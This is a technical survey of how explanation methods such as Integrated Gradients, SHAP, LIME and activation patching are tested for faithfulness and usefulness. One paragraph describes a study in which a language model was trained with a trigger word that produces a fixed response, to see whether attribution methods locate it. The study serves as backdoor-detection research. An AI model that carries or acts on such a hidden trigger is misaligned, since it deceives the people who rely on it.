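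Later work shows how much the choice of intervention matters. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adapted the bird experiment to other kinds of data, including a table with three numerical features. They divided each feature's range into 100 steps and defined its importance as the fall in the score when the feature goes down by one step. This is almost exactly the derivative divided by 100, so the plain gradient came first, with a similarity to the key of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.64 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for LIME. If they had set each feature to zero instead, the gradient would have lost much of this advantage.

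Which method scores higher also depends on how agreement is measured. On black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.38 and LIME 0.29. But on a measure of how well a map separates important pixels from random ones, LIME scored 0.93 and Integrated Gradients 0.51, where guessing would score 0.5. LIME's superpixels followed the edge of the silhouette, so LIME found the bird easily but was poor at telling the parts apart.

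### Networks built by hand

Another way to know a classifier's reasons is to write its weights by hand. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each isolate one kind of behaviour, much as programmers write unit tests for single functions. In one network, one feature cancels another. In a second, the weight of one feature depends on the value of another, as when salary counts for more in one age group. A third treats zero as a meaningful value, as it is for heart rate. Others compute logical functions such as OR.

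The table gives the average squared error against the key, so lower is better.

| Method | Cancellation | Changing weight | Meaningful zero | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 3.287 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.352 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

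Gradient methods can miss the effects of inputs that cancel each other. Suppose a one-unit network has the score max(0, x − 10c), with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. The unit stays off along the path from the baseline to the input, so Integrated Gradients assigns zero to both x and c. Shapley values also include the case of x without c, where the score is 1, so they assign 0.5 to x and −0.5 to c.

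Even when the function is known, there can be more than one way to divide the credit among its inputs. Suppose salary has a weight of 1 in age group 0 and 3 in age group 1, so a salary of 1 in group 1 scores 3. Gradient times input credits all 3 to salary, and since its error in the table is zero, the key must do the same. Shapley values, measured from zero, credit 2 to salary and 1 to age group, because changing the group would lower the score from 3 to 1. Their error of 0.073 therefore probably reflects a different way of dividing the credit, not a mistake about the network.

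KernelSHAP's large gap from the other Shapley estimate is more likely due to too few samples than to its use of a linear model, which is how Lee and colleagues explain its errors. With enough samples, KernelSHAP's fit gives the exact Shapley values even for a non-linear function.

The tests also exposed a software bug. In one network, some features add the same amount to every logit and so cannot affect the probabilities. DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline, should give these features an attribution of zero. The version in Captum, a popular software library, had an error of 62.9. The error fell to zero when Lee and colleagues explained the logits and applied the adjustment that DeepLIFT's inventors recommend for logits. The bug would have been harder to confirm on a photograph, where a strange saliency map may be correct.

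### Suppressor variables

In the experiment that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR, a linear model could use features that carried no information about the label to cancel noise. Statisticians call such features suppressor variables. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two measurements:

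x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The signal s determines the label, and d is unrelated noise. The best classifier computes x₁ − x₂, which equals s, so x₂ is a suppressor. For instance, a program that detects epilepsy might take the reading from a sensor over the affected brain region and subtract the noise picked up by a sensor elsewhere.

The classifier's weights are 1 and −1, so most attribution methods treat the two measurements as equally important. Gjølbye and colleagues call the attribution to x₂ a false positive, because x₂ has no statistical relationship with the label. A doctor who used the map to locate the epilepsy would look at the wrong region.

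But x₂ does affect the output. If s is 2 and d is 5, then x₁ is 7, x₂ is 5, and the output is 2. Replacing x₂ with 0 raises the output to 7. By a model key, which Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use, a map that omitted x₂ would be wrong. An engineer who trusted that map and unplugged the second sensor would make the classifier's output wrong.

The two groups use different criteria for which features an explanation should mark. Gjølbye and colleagues want a feature to be marked only if it is related to the label, which is reasonable for someone studying the disease. But when the goal is faithfulness, marking a suppressor is not an error.

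To fix this for linear classifiers, they replace each weight with the covariance between the feature and the classifier's output. In the example, the output s varies with x₁ but not with x₂, so x₂ gets zero. Their own method, PatternLocal, extends this to non-linear classifiers by fitting a linear model around one input, as LIME does, and then measuring how each feature varies with that model's output among nearby training examples.

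They also derive a value of zero for the suppressor in a non-linear example, but they use covariances from the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the data spread out almost evenly in every direction, so the relationships between features disappear. PatternLocal would then return the linear model's own weights, including the suppressor's. It therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to show how the features share noise.

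Suppressors also occur in images. XAI-TRIS, the benchmark that Gjølbye and colleagues used, hides T-shaped and L-shaped figures in noise. In one version the noise is smooth, so pixels outside a figure carry information about the noise inside it. A network can use those pixels to help detect the figure, but the answer key marks only the figure itself. The same problem could affect the shapes on *Where's Waldo?* pages, since a network may use the surrounding pattern to locate a shape's edge.

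### Planted signals and unsuspecting users

Developers often want a map to reveal a classifier's reliance on a shortcut, and researchers can test whether it does by building a shortcut into the training images. Lee and colleagues placed shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In the balanced images, every background appeared equally often with every object, while in the imbalanced images, some backgrounds went with particular objects. Integrated Gradients put 95% of the attribution inside the object's outline for a convolutional network trained on the balanced images and 53% for one trained on the imbalanced images. On average, the maps reflected the shortcut, although the 53% figure varied widely between training runs.

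For a vision transformer the shares were 68% and 49%. Roughly a third of the attribution fell on the background even when the transformer was trained without a shortcut, so a developer who saw that result might wrongly suspect one. The comparison was informative because the researchers had both networks, whereas a developer normally has only one.

In Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 debugging tests, maps put weight on a misleading background, but the researchers already knew what to look for. In 2022 they studied the developer's situation more directly. They planted signals in training images, confirmed that the classifiers relied on them, and tested whether explanations would reveal a signal to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective at this, especially when the signal was a change such as a background blur rather than a visible object. Attribution maps also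 sometimes pointed to a signal that the classifier did not use.

A signal like blur is hard to find because a map shows which parts of an image the classifier relies on, but not which properties of those parts matter. If a classifier recognises dogs by the blur behind them, a perfect map marks the background, just as it would if the classifier relied on grass there. Someone who already suspects the blur can sharpen the background and run the classifier again, but the map alone gives little reason to try this.

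### What localisation scores measure

Localisation scores, like the pointing game, compare a map with a hand-drawn outline. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) computed such scores for 11 networks on three image datasets. For an outline containing 1,000 pixels, their main measure is the fraction of the map's 1,000 highest-ranked pixels that lie inside it. A random map's average score would equal the share of the image that the outline covers. The table shows that share beside the range of scores across the networks.

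| Images | Share inside the outline | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 18.1% | 20–24% | 20–35% |
| Cats and dogs | 29.7% | 33–36% | 31–46% |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 1.4% | 1.8–3.2% | 0.9–2.4% |

Most of these scores are not far above chance, even for cats and dogs, which nearly all the networks classified almost perfectly. The networks scored between 0.77 and 0.87 on collapsed lungs, where 0.5 is guessing, but the maps barely overlapped with the areas experts had marked. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on something outside those areas, and add that such small outlines make the score sensitive to slight errors. The maps may also be wrong. The score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, but blurring the marked area and running the network again would show whether the network needs that area.

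Cedro and Chlebus made 90 comparisons between networks of different sizes, and the largest network scored significantly better in only 11. The scores measure how well maps match outlines, so they do not show whether explanations of larger networks are more faithful.

Localisation and removal scores can also rank methods in opposite orders. Myana and colleagues tested IDGI, a version of Integrated Gradients that weights pixels by their squared gradients, on a vision transformer. IDGI had a better deletion score than SmoothGrad (0.49 against 0.80, where lower is better) but overlapped less with the object's outline (0.007 against 0.115). The way they measured overlap may be part of the reason. They scaled each map from 0 to 1 and kept the pixels above a series of thresholds, so a map with a few extremely bright pixels would keep almost nothing, even if all those pixels lay on the object.

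An outline is a much better test when the experiment also controls where the evidence can be, as with balanced backgrounds. Domeniconi and colleagues used their shapes in this way to check the removal scores. One common score, Average Drop, dims each pixel according to the map and measures how much confidence the classifier loses. A map with the value 0.5 almost everywhere did about as well on Average Drop as real maps, while ROAD correctly gave this uninformative map a low score. Average Drop also agreed least with the answer keys, both for the shapes and for the cartoon birds.

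### Do toy results transfer?

Cartoon birds and hand-built networks are far simpler than the models people need to explain, so tests on them can hide or exaggerate a method's weaknesses. Lee and colleagues concede that performance on their networks may not carry over, and their own results include an example of exaggeration. Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built cancellation network but only 0.060 on networks trained for the same task. The researchers suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients vanish.

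Hesse and colleagues reply that there is little reason to trust a method on harder images if it struggles to explain a network trained on cartoon birds. They also tried real backgrounds and textured parts, which hardly changed the results because the networks learned to ignore them. They recommend using FunnyBirds alongside tests on natural images. Their argument is a good reason to use toy images to find faults in explanation methods, but a method's high score on the birds is still weak evidence that it explains a large model faithfully.

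Researchers can also train a larger model to respond to a known trigger, but it is less certain that the trigger alone explains the response. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of a language model with about a billion parameters to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared. In the version that obeyed the trigger more reliably, removing one word at a time put all the attribution on the trigger, while sampled Shapley values put 67% there and Integrated Gradients put 4%. The other version kept more of its general ability, and no method put more than 8% on the trigger, although the methods ranked in the same order. The attributions may have been less accurate for that version, or other words in the prompt may also have influenced its response.

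## What users can infer from an attribution

People usually want an attribution to answer a question about the model. A patient may want to know whether lower blood pressure would reduce the risk a model predicts, and a developer may want to know whether changing a watermark would affect a classifier's output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) judges attributions by how well they answer such questions, and proves that Integrated Gradients and SHAP can do no better than guessing by this standard.

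### A question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a choice between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near a given input. For example, one hypothesis might be that slightly increasing a feature raises the score, and the other that it lowers the score. The user sees the attribution but not the model, and uses some rule to choose a hypothesis. The rule can be as simple as answering "raises" whenever the attribution is positive, or complicated and partly random.

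Sensitivity and specificity measure how good the rule is. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "raises" across all the models for which that answer is right, and specificity is the equivalent for "lowers". Tossing a fair coin gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "raises" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both strategies ignore the attribution and have a sum of 1, so a useful rule must have a sum above 1.

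The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the score minus the average score over the baseline, which may be a single input or a distribution of inputs. In a model that sums separate functions of single features, linearity ensures that each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, while the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME are not complete in general.

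### An attribution with the wrong sign

A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Let the score be

f(x) = 2x² − x

and let the input be x = 1, where the score is 1. The baseline is −0.9 or 0.9 with equal odds. The score is 2.52 at −0.9 and 0.72 at 0.9, which gives an average of 1.62. With only one feature, completeness leaves no choice about the attribution:

attribution of x = 1 − 1.62 = −0.62

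The derivative, 4x − 1, is +3 at x = 1, and raising x to 1.1 raises the score to 1.32. A user would therefore be wrong to take the negative number to mean that raising x would lower the score.

The user can't fix this by reversing the rule. The straight line g(x) = 1.62 − 0.62x also has a score of 1 at x = 1 and an average of 1.62 over the baseline, so its attribution is also −0.62, but raising x lowers its score. A rule that uses only the input, the score and the attribution can't distinguish the two models. If it outputs "raises" with probability p, it is right with probability p for the curve and 1 − p for the line, and these probabilities add up to 1.

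The value −0.62 is still correct in that replacing x with a value drawn from the baseline would raise the score by 0.62 on average. The error is using this comparison with distant inputs to predict the effect of a small change.

### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with any number of features. For every complete and linear method and every rule for reading its attributions, sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1. This requires two assumptions:

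- The class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input places little restriction on its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
- The baseline puts some of its weight outside the region that the question is about.

The proof starts with any model and leaves it unchanged near the input, but raises or lowers its score elsewhere, where the baseline has some weight. This changes the baseline average and therefore the attribution. By choosing the size of the alteration, one can give the attribution any value. One can therefore take a model whose score rises with the feature and another whose score falls, and alter both far from the input until their attributions match, so that no rule can tell them apart from the attribution.

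With several features, completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so the proof uses models that are sums of single-feature functions. Linearity then reduces the problem to the one-feature case, and the construction can be repeated for each feature.

The argument depends on both assumptions. If the user knew that the model was a straight line, the user could calculate its slope from the attribution, which gives −0.62 in the example. Moving the baseline close to the input would also help. With a baseline of 0.99, the attribution for f is 1 − 0.9702, or about 0.03, which has the right sign. But this is almost exactly the derivative times the distance of 0.01, so the method would then be little more than the gradient times a small step. A baseline that close also no longer represents the absence of the feature.

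### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Sensitivity and specificity are both worst-case measures, so a single difficult model can lower either one. A defender of SHAP could reasonably object that networks trained on real data are not designed to mislead, and that the attribution may have the right sign for most of them.

Bilodeau and colleagues reply with an average-case result for functions of the form axⁿ − x, the family to which the worked example belongs. Simple arithmetic shows how a whole range of these functions can mislead. With n = 2, x = 1 and the same baseline as before,

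attribution = 0.19a − 1
slope = 2a − 1

Even for this ordinary parabola, which has no unusual bumps or distant alterations, the attribution is negative and the slope positive for every a between 0.5 and about 5.26. If a were equally likely to be any number from 0 to 6, the attribution would have the wrong sign nearly 80% of the time.

But the figure depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 0, the attribution is a − 1, which has the wrong sign only when a is between 0.5 and 1, so it has the right sign in the original example, where a = 2. The average case also depends on how one samples the models, and nobody knows how to describe the distribution of trained networks. The reply shows that failure need not be rare, but only experiments can show how often it happens in practice.

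Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on eight datasets, with ten trained networks for each. They examined whether a user could infer two things from an attribution: whether raising or lowering a feature would move the score in the desired direction (recourse), and whether the score depended on the feature at all when it varied near its present value (spurious features). SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed near chance on both. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on tabular data, where each feature is a separate measurement, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

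These results are the best answer to the worst-case objection, because nobody chose the networks to make the methods fail. But they concern particular questions about individual features. Whether a classifier relies on the background is a question about a large region, and the planted-shortcut experiments suggest that Integrated Gradients can provide some information about that kind of reliance.

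### When the gradient is enough

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the gradient answers the recourse question correctly if the change is small enough. The reason is the definition of a derivative. When the derivative is positive, there is some distance within which raising the feature raises the score. How far this holds depends on how quickly the derivative can change. If the second derivative never exceeds β in size, then for an increase of t,

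f(x + t) − f(x) ≥ t × f′(x) − β × t² / 2

The right-hand side is positive as long as t is less than 2f′(x)/β. In the example, the derivative is 3 and the second derivative is 4, so the gradient reliably gives the direction of change up to a distance of 1.5. The same bound applies to decreases in x. Lowering x keeps the score below its starting value of 1 until x reaches −0.5. Half of the baseline lies beyond that point, at −0.9, and the high score there makes the attribution negative.

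A user who sees only the gradient doesn't know β, which limits the proof's practical use. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what a user learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. The user starts with a class of possible models and learns the score at one input, which rules out some of them. The explanation is informative if it then rules out some pattern of scores on other inputs drawn at random. This test is easy to pass, because information about a tiny region around the input is enough.

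The gradient still fails this test when the class contains all differentiable functions. Given any finite set of other inputs, one can change the function only in a neighbourhood of the explained input that contains none of them. This can give the function any gradient at the explained input while leaving its scores at the other inputs unchanged. Limiting the size of the gradient doesn't help. The gradient becomes informative if we also limit how fast it can change, which is the role of β above.

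Günther and colleagues proved a similar result for SHAP and decision trees, which score an input through a series of yes-or-no tests on single features. SHAP is uninformative if a tree can have any number of tests and informative if there is a known limit. Without a limit, it stays uninformative even when the model is a sum of separate trees, one for each feature. SHAP then recovers each feature's contribution exactly, but users can't infer the contribution at neighbouring values from the contribution at one value if the tree's output can jump between them. Explanations for any finite number of inputs don't solve the problem either.

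Günther and colleagues' standard counts only what the user can exclude with certainty, which is stricter than most people need. A trained network is unlikely to have a sharp bend at exactly the input someone chose to explain, and the researchers leave a version based on probabilities for later work. They also restrict their results to tabular data. But their proofs lead directly to a practical recommendation to publish an explanation together with information about how quickly the model's output can change. For example, a user can infer much more from a slope of 3 if they know that it holds up to a distance of 1.5.

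If image gradients fluctuate over changes too faint to see, as Smilkov and colleagues found, then the gradient at the original photograph is a poor guide even to modest changes. This may explain part of the difference between the results for tabular data and images in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues.

### Asking the model directly

A user who has stated the question precisely may not need an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input in the way the question describes and running the model again. In the one-feature example, a single run at x = 1.1 shows whether that increase raises the score. If the question covers a range of changes, or changes to several features at once, the user can sample from that range and look at the resulting scores. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a guarantee for this procedure and estimated that it requires about 20,000 evaluations,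 about two and a half times the 8,000 that RISE used for one map on ResNet-50.

The recourse question complicates the dispute between perturbations and gradients because methods of either kind can succeed or fail at it. Direct querying, a perturbation method, succeeds. SHAP also records the model's real responses to altered inputs, but it fails because it averages responses to large changes, many of them far from the input, into one number. Integrated Gradients fails in the same way, although it uses derivatives. The plain gradient, which Fong and Vedaldi criticised for describing only small changes, succeeds when the question is about small changes.

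Conversely, the gradient is a poor guide to what happens when a feature is removed, as in the example of the saver's two investments. Fong and Vedaldi tested such a removal directly on the classifier by blurring the spoon. This evidence suggests that how well a method's changes match those the user cares about matters more than whether the method uses perturbations or gradients.

To query a model directly, a user needs access to it, which a developer usually has and a patient doesn't. For photographs, the user must still make an altered image that represents the question, with the same difficulty of filling in removed regions. The user must also know what to ask, and an attribution may still help by suggesting what to test.

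### People as predictors

The theorem concerns the best possible rule for reading an attribution. Real users may do worse than this rule because they misread maps, or better because they know things about the world that the attribution leaves out. Researchers study how well users do through simulatability, the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) presents simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a person or a language model. This is close to Fong and Vedaldi's definition of an explanation as a rule that predicts the classifier's responses, except that the person has to work out the rule.

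Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran the largest test of this kind for saliency maps, with 1,150 participants. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted its answers on seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps matters because participants could otherwise get the answer from a map without learning how the classifier works.

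In one of the three tasks, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. Another used leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't separate by shape. The third used two kinds of fox that a standard ImageNet classifier often confuses. For the huskies and the foxes, the researchers showed equal numbers of images that the classifier had labeled correctly and incorrectly, so participants who named the animal correctly every time would match the classifier only half the time.

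The Utility score is the participants' accuracy with maps divided by the accuracy of a group that saw no maps, combined over the three sessions. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference. The last row is for a control group, which saw maps that highlighted visually striking areas and were made without the classifier.

| Maps shown | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
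| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

For the huskies, people predicted the classifier's answers significantly better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad maps than with no maps. After all three sessions, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the answers, against 62.9% for those who had seen none. For the leaves, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly. No method helped with the foxes.

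Integrated Gradients helped participants with the leaves even though it is complete and linear. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the participants saw 15 examples instead of one and predicted answers on new photographs, not the effect of a small change to one feature. They could also use what they knew about pictures. Someone who repeatedly sees a map highlight the snow can guess that snow matters, which amounts to assuming that the classifier follows a fairly simple rule. Günther and colleagues found that explanations become informative under such assumptions, but a person who makes them may be wrong about the classifier.

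Colin and colleagues then checked whether deletion scores predicted which maps would help people. They found at most a weak relationship, in which better deletion scores went with less useful maps. For the huskies and the leaves, some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. Six methods and two tasks in which any maps helped provide too few data points to establish that faithfulness harms usefulness. The deletion score is also a doubtful measure of faithfulness, so the result may reflect problems with the score more than any effect of faithfulness.

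Their preferred explanation for the foxes is that a map shows where to look but not what to look for, the same limit that makes a background blur hard to find. As evidence, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This is a correlation across three tasks that also differ in other ways.

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which explains a classifier by recurring visual patterns, offers a way to examine that explanation. It finds a small set of internal features that reproduce the prediction, then blurs parts of the image until a feature switches off, which links the feature to a region. Geng, Jiang and colleagues repeated the Utility test with 465 participants, comparing *VisionLogic* with two earlier methods based on visual concepts, ACE and CRAFT. *VisionLogic* scored higher than both in all three tasks, and its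 lead over both was statistically significant for huskies and wolves and for otters and beavers, but not for the foxes. Information about what to look for should have helped most with the foxes, but participants without explanations already predicted 84% to 89% of the answers on that task, which left little room for improvement. ACE was also easy to beat, since it scored 1.01 for the huskies and 0.96 for the otters, about the same as no explanation.

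### Setting the correctness of an explanation

Comparing explanation methods can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because their maps also differ in sharpness, coverage and complexity. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore made explanations that looked alike and differed only in correctness. They drew random wavy curves and added either a peak or a valley to each at a random place. A simulated AI classified each curve by which of the two it had. A coloured band marked the part of the curve the AI had supposedly used. Participants needed the band to find the added peak or valley, because the curve had other bumps of about the same size.

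The band covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true region, and each of the 200 participants saw only one of these levels. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more, with the band still visible.

| Overlap with the true region | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
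| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at the 70% and 55% levels than at 100%, but the difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. At the two lowest levels, nobody predicted more than 75% of the answers correctly. Errors in an explanation can therefore make it useless to users, though small improvements in a faithfulness score may make no noticeable difference.

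Even when the bands were fully correct, some participants predicted the model very well while others stayed near chance, and most could not name the pattern. A failure to predict the model is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is unfaithful, which is a reason not to treat simulatability as a kind of faithfulness. Baer and colleagues also asked participants to rate the explanations. The ratings were related to accuracy only when the bands were fully correct, so users of the worse explanations couldn't tell how well they understood the model.

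The experiment used no trained model, and the only kind of error it included was a band shifted to one side. Real attributions can have other errors, such as marking several wrong regions along with the right one, and people may stop learning from them at a different level of error.

### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers now have language models make the predictions. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues tested this on text classifiers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). They gave a language model examples of a classifier's answers, with or without explanations, and asked it to predict the classifier's answers on new texts. The explanations included LIME attributions for individual words.

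Attributions significantly improved the predictions of one of the language models, Qwen-3.5-9B, but the gain was small compared with the variation between experiments. The language models mostly seemed to solve the classification task themselves. Given only the task and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour, they matched more than 70% of its answers on several datasets. The classifier had misclassified half of the test texts, so always giving the correct label would have matched only 50% of its answers. To reach 70%, the language models had to share at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

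Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that named the predicted class, for example "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it beat every other concept-based explanation they tested because it revealed what the anonymous labels stood for. They recommend including such a dummy in every test with hidden class names. They also recommend using more of the texts that the classifier gets wrong, where knowing the right answer doesn't help.

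## Removing words and patching activations in language models

A language model takes a text and scores every token in a fixed vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model can classify a film review if a prompt asks for "positive" or "negative" and we compare the scores of those two words. An attribution gives each token in the text a number.

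Gradient and perturbation methods for images can also be applied to language models. The network represents each token by an embedding, a long list of numbers, so the gradient has one derivative for every number in the list. A gradient method may report the overall size of these derivatives, or multiply each by its embedding value and add up the products. Perturbation methods, which remove a token and run the model again, are still much slower. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, timed both on film reviews with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters. The plain gradient took 0.63 seconds per review, while Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token's representation at a time, took 45.2 seconds.

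### What removing a word can mean

In the sentence "The film was never boring", deleting "never" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning. Deleting "film" leaves the ungrammatical "The was never boring" and moves every later word forward one place. Other methods keep the word's position but replace the word with a special mask token or set its embedding to zero. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) instead blocks attention, the mechanism that passes information between positions, so that no other position receives any from the hidden token. Replacing "never" with "often" keeps the sentence natural but adds new evidence, just as painting part of an image green may suggest grass.

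The effect of removing a word also depends on whether it is removed before or after the network processes the sentence. After processing, the representations of the other words contain traces of it. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compared deleting a word before processing with masking it afterwards. The effects agreed moderately for the predicted strength of sentiment and only weakly for the class probability. Deletion also shifted the other words' positions, so the leftover traces may not explain the whole difference.

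*Double Trouble* (2021) found that deleting a single word lowered a classifier's accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points on three tasks, while deleting about half the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Some of that loss must come from missing information, so accuracy alone doesn't show how unfamiliar the shortened text is to the model.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured the strangeness of altered sentences more directly. They counted an altered sentence as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives results for a Gemma model trained to follow instructions. The ranges cover three attribution methods for choosing the words and, for rewriting, also three editing models.

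| Treatment of the chosen words | Out-of-distribution sentences |
|---|---|
| Rewrite with a second language model | 1–11% |
| Erase | 20–81% |
| Set attention to zero | 63–81% |
| Replace with a mask token | 93–99% |
| Replace with an "unknown" token | 97–100% |

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* had recommended the mask token and the attention mask as the least disruptive choices. The difference probably comes from training. Some language models are trained to fill in masked words, so their training text includes masks, whereas Gemma was trained to predict the next token of ordinary text.

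Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested attributions by having a second model, the editor, rewrite the top-ranked words to change the classifier's answer. An attribution scores well if few words have to change. With one of the editors and a Gemma classifier fine-tuned on film reviews, an average of 33.5% of the tokens had to change when they were ranked by gradient size, and 35.5% when they were ranked by erasing one token at a time. The figure was 44.1% for KernelSHAP, 44.6% for a random ranking and 45.7% for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients used only five points between baseline and input, well below the 20 to 300 its inventors recommend, which may partly explain its poor result. The scores also depend on which words the editor can use to reverse a sentence, so they reflect the editor as well as the classifier.

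### Scores that favour maps with larger numbers

Another way to soften the disturbance is to remove tokens at random, with probabilities set by the attribution. Two standard scores do this. If a token has an attribution of 0.8, the sufficiency test keeps it with probability 0.8 and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. The comprehensiveness test does the reverse and removes it with probability 0.8. Let D be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the full text and for the altered text, and let D₀ be that distance when every embedding is zero. The scores are

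Soft-NS (sufficiency) = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

Soft-NC (comprehensiveness) = D / D₀

Higher scores are better on both tests. Huang and Chan noticed that an attribution map can raise both scores just by having larger values, because it then keeps more tokens in the first test and removes more in the second. On film reviews with Llama, random attributions kept 80 words on average and came second of eight methods on Soft-NS, with 0.132, while Value Zeroing kept 8 words and came last, with 0.032.

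Their correction raises every attribution to a power α, chosen separately for each map so that the map's average equals a target such as 0.5. All methods then keep the same expected number of tokens. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the curve. On the same reviews, random attributions fell to last place for both Llama and Mistral. Value Zeroing came first for one model and second for the other.

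The correction removes a serious fault, but the scale of a map's scores can still matter. For a three-word text, the maps (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) differ only by a factor of three. With a target of 0.5, the correction turns them into about (0.86, 0.47, 0.17) and (0.61, 0.51, 0.38). Both now keep 1.5 words on average, but the first keeps its top word with a probability of about 0.86, compared with 0.61 for the second.

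The corrected comprehensiveness score also separates methods poorly. On each model, random attributions had a better average over five datasets than at least two real methods. Huang and Chan's own gradient method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average on both models, but on one of them three other methods would have been ahead without a dataset of yes-or-no questions, where scores were several times larger than on the other datasets. No method was clearly best on sufficiency, and most beat random attributions only when the test kept more than half of the text. Researchers still use the uncorrected scores, for example in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026).

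### Patching an activation

Researchers can also intervene inside the network with activation patching. They run the model on two texts, copy one internal value from the second run into the first, and let the rest of the network continue from there. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt that names the city Barcelona and leaves the model to supply the country, and a second prompt that names Beijing instead. If copying one component's value from the Beijing run makes "Spain" much less probable, that component carried information the model needed for the answer.

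Let a be the component's value in the first run, a′ its value in the second, and F the score as a function of that value, with the first text fixed. Then

activation patching effect = F(a′) − F(a)

attribution patching estimate = (a′ − a) × derivative of F at a

Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate the effect that activation patching measures. It treats the network above the patched component as linear, multiplies the change in each of the component's values by the gradient with respect to that value, and adds up the products.

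Suppose the score is ten times the sigmoid of a, where a sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. A token's attention weight follows this kind of curve when only that token's match with the reading position changes.

| Change in a | True effect | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 6 to 0 | −4.98 | −0.15 |
| 0 to 6 | 4.98 | 15.00 |

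The estimate is good for the small change. At a = 6 the sigmoid is saturated, so the gradient is close to zero and the estimate leaves out almost all of the effect. Moving from 0 to 6 instead makes the estimate too large, because the sigmoid is steep at 0 and then flattens.

Attribution patching is attractive because it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all components, while activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each one. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron values on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. They therefore use the gradient to make a shortlist and then patch the components on it. Patching exposes components that the gradient overrated, but it doesn't test those left off the shortlist.

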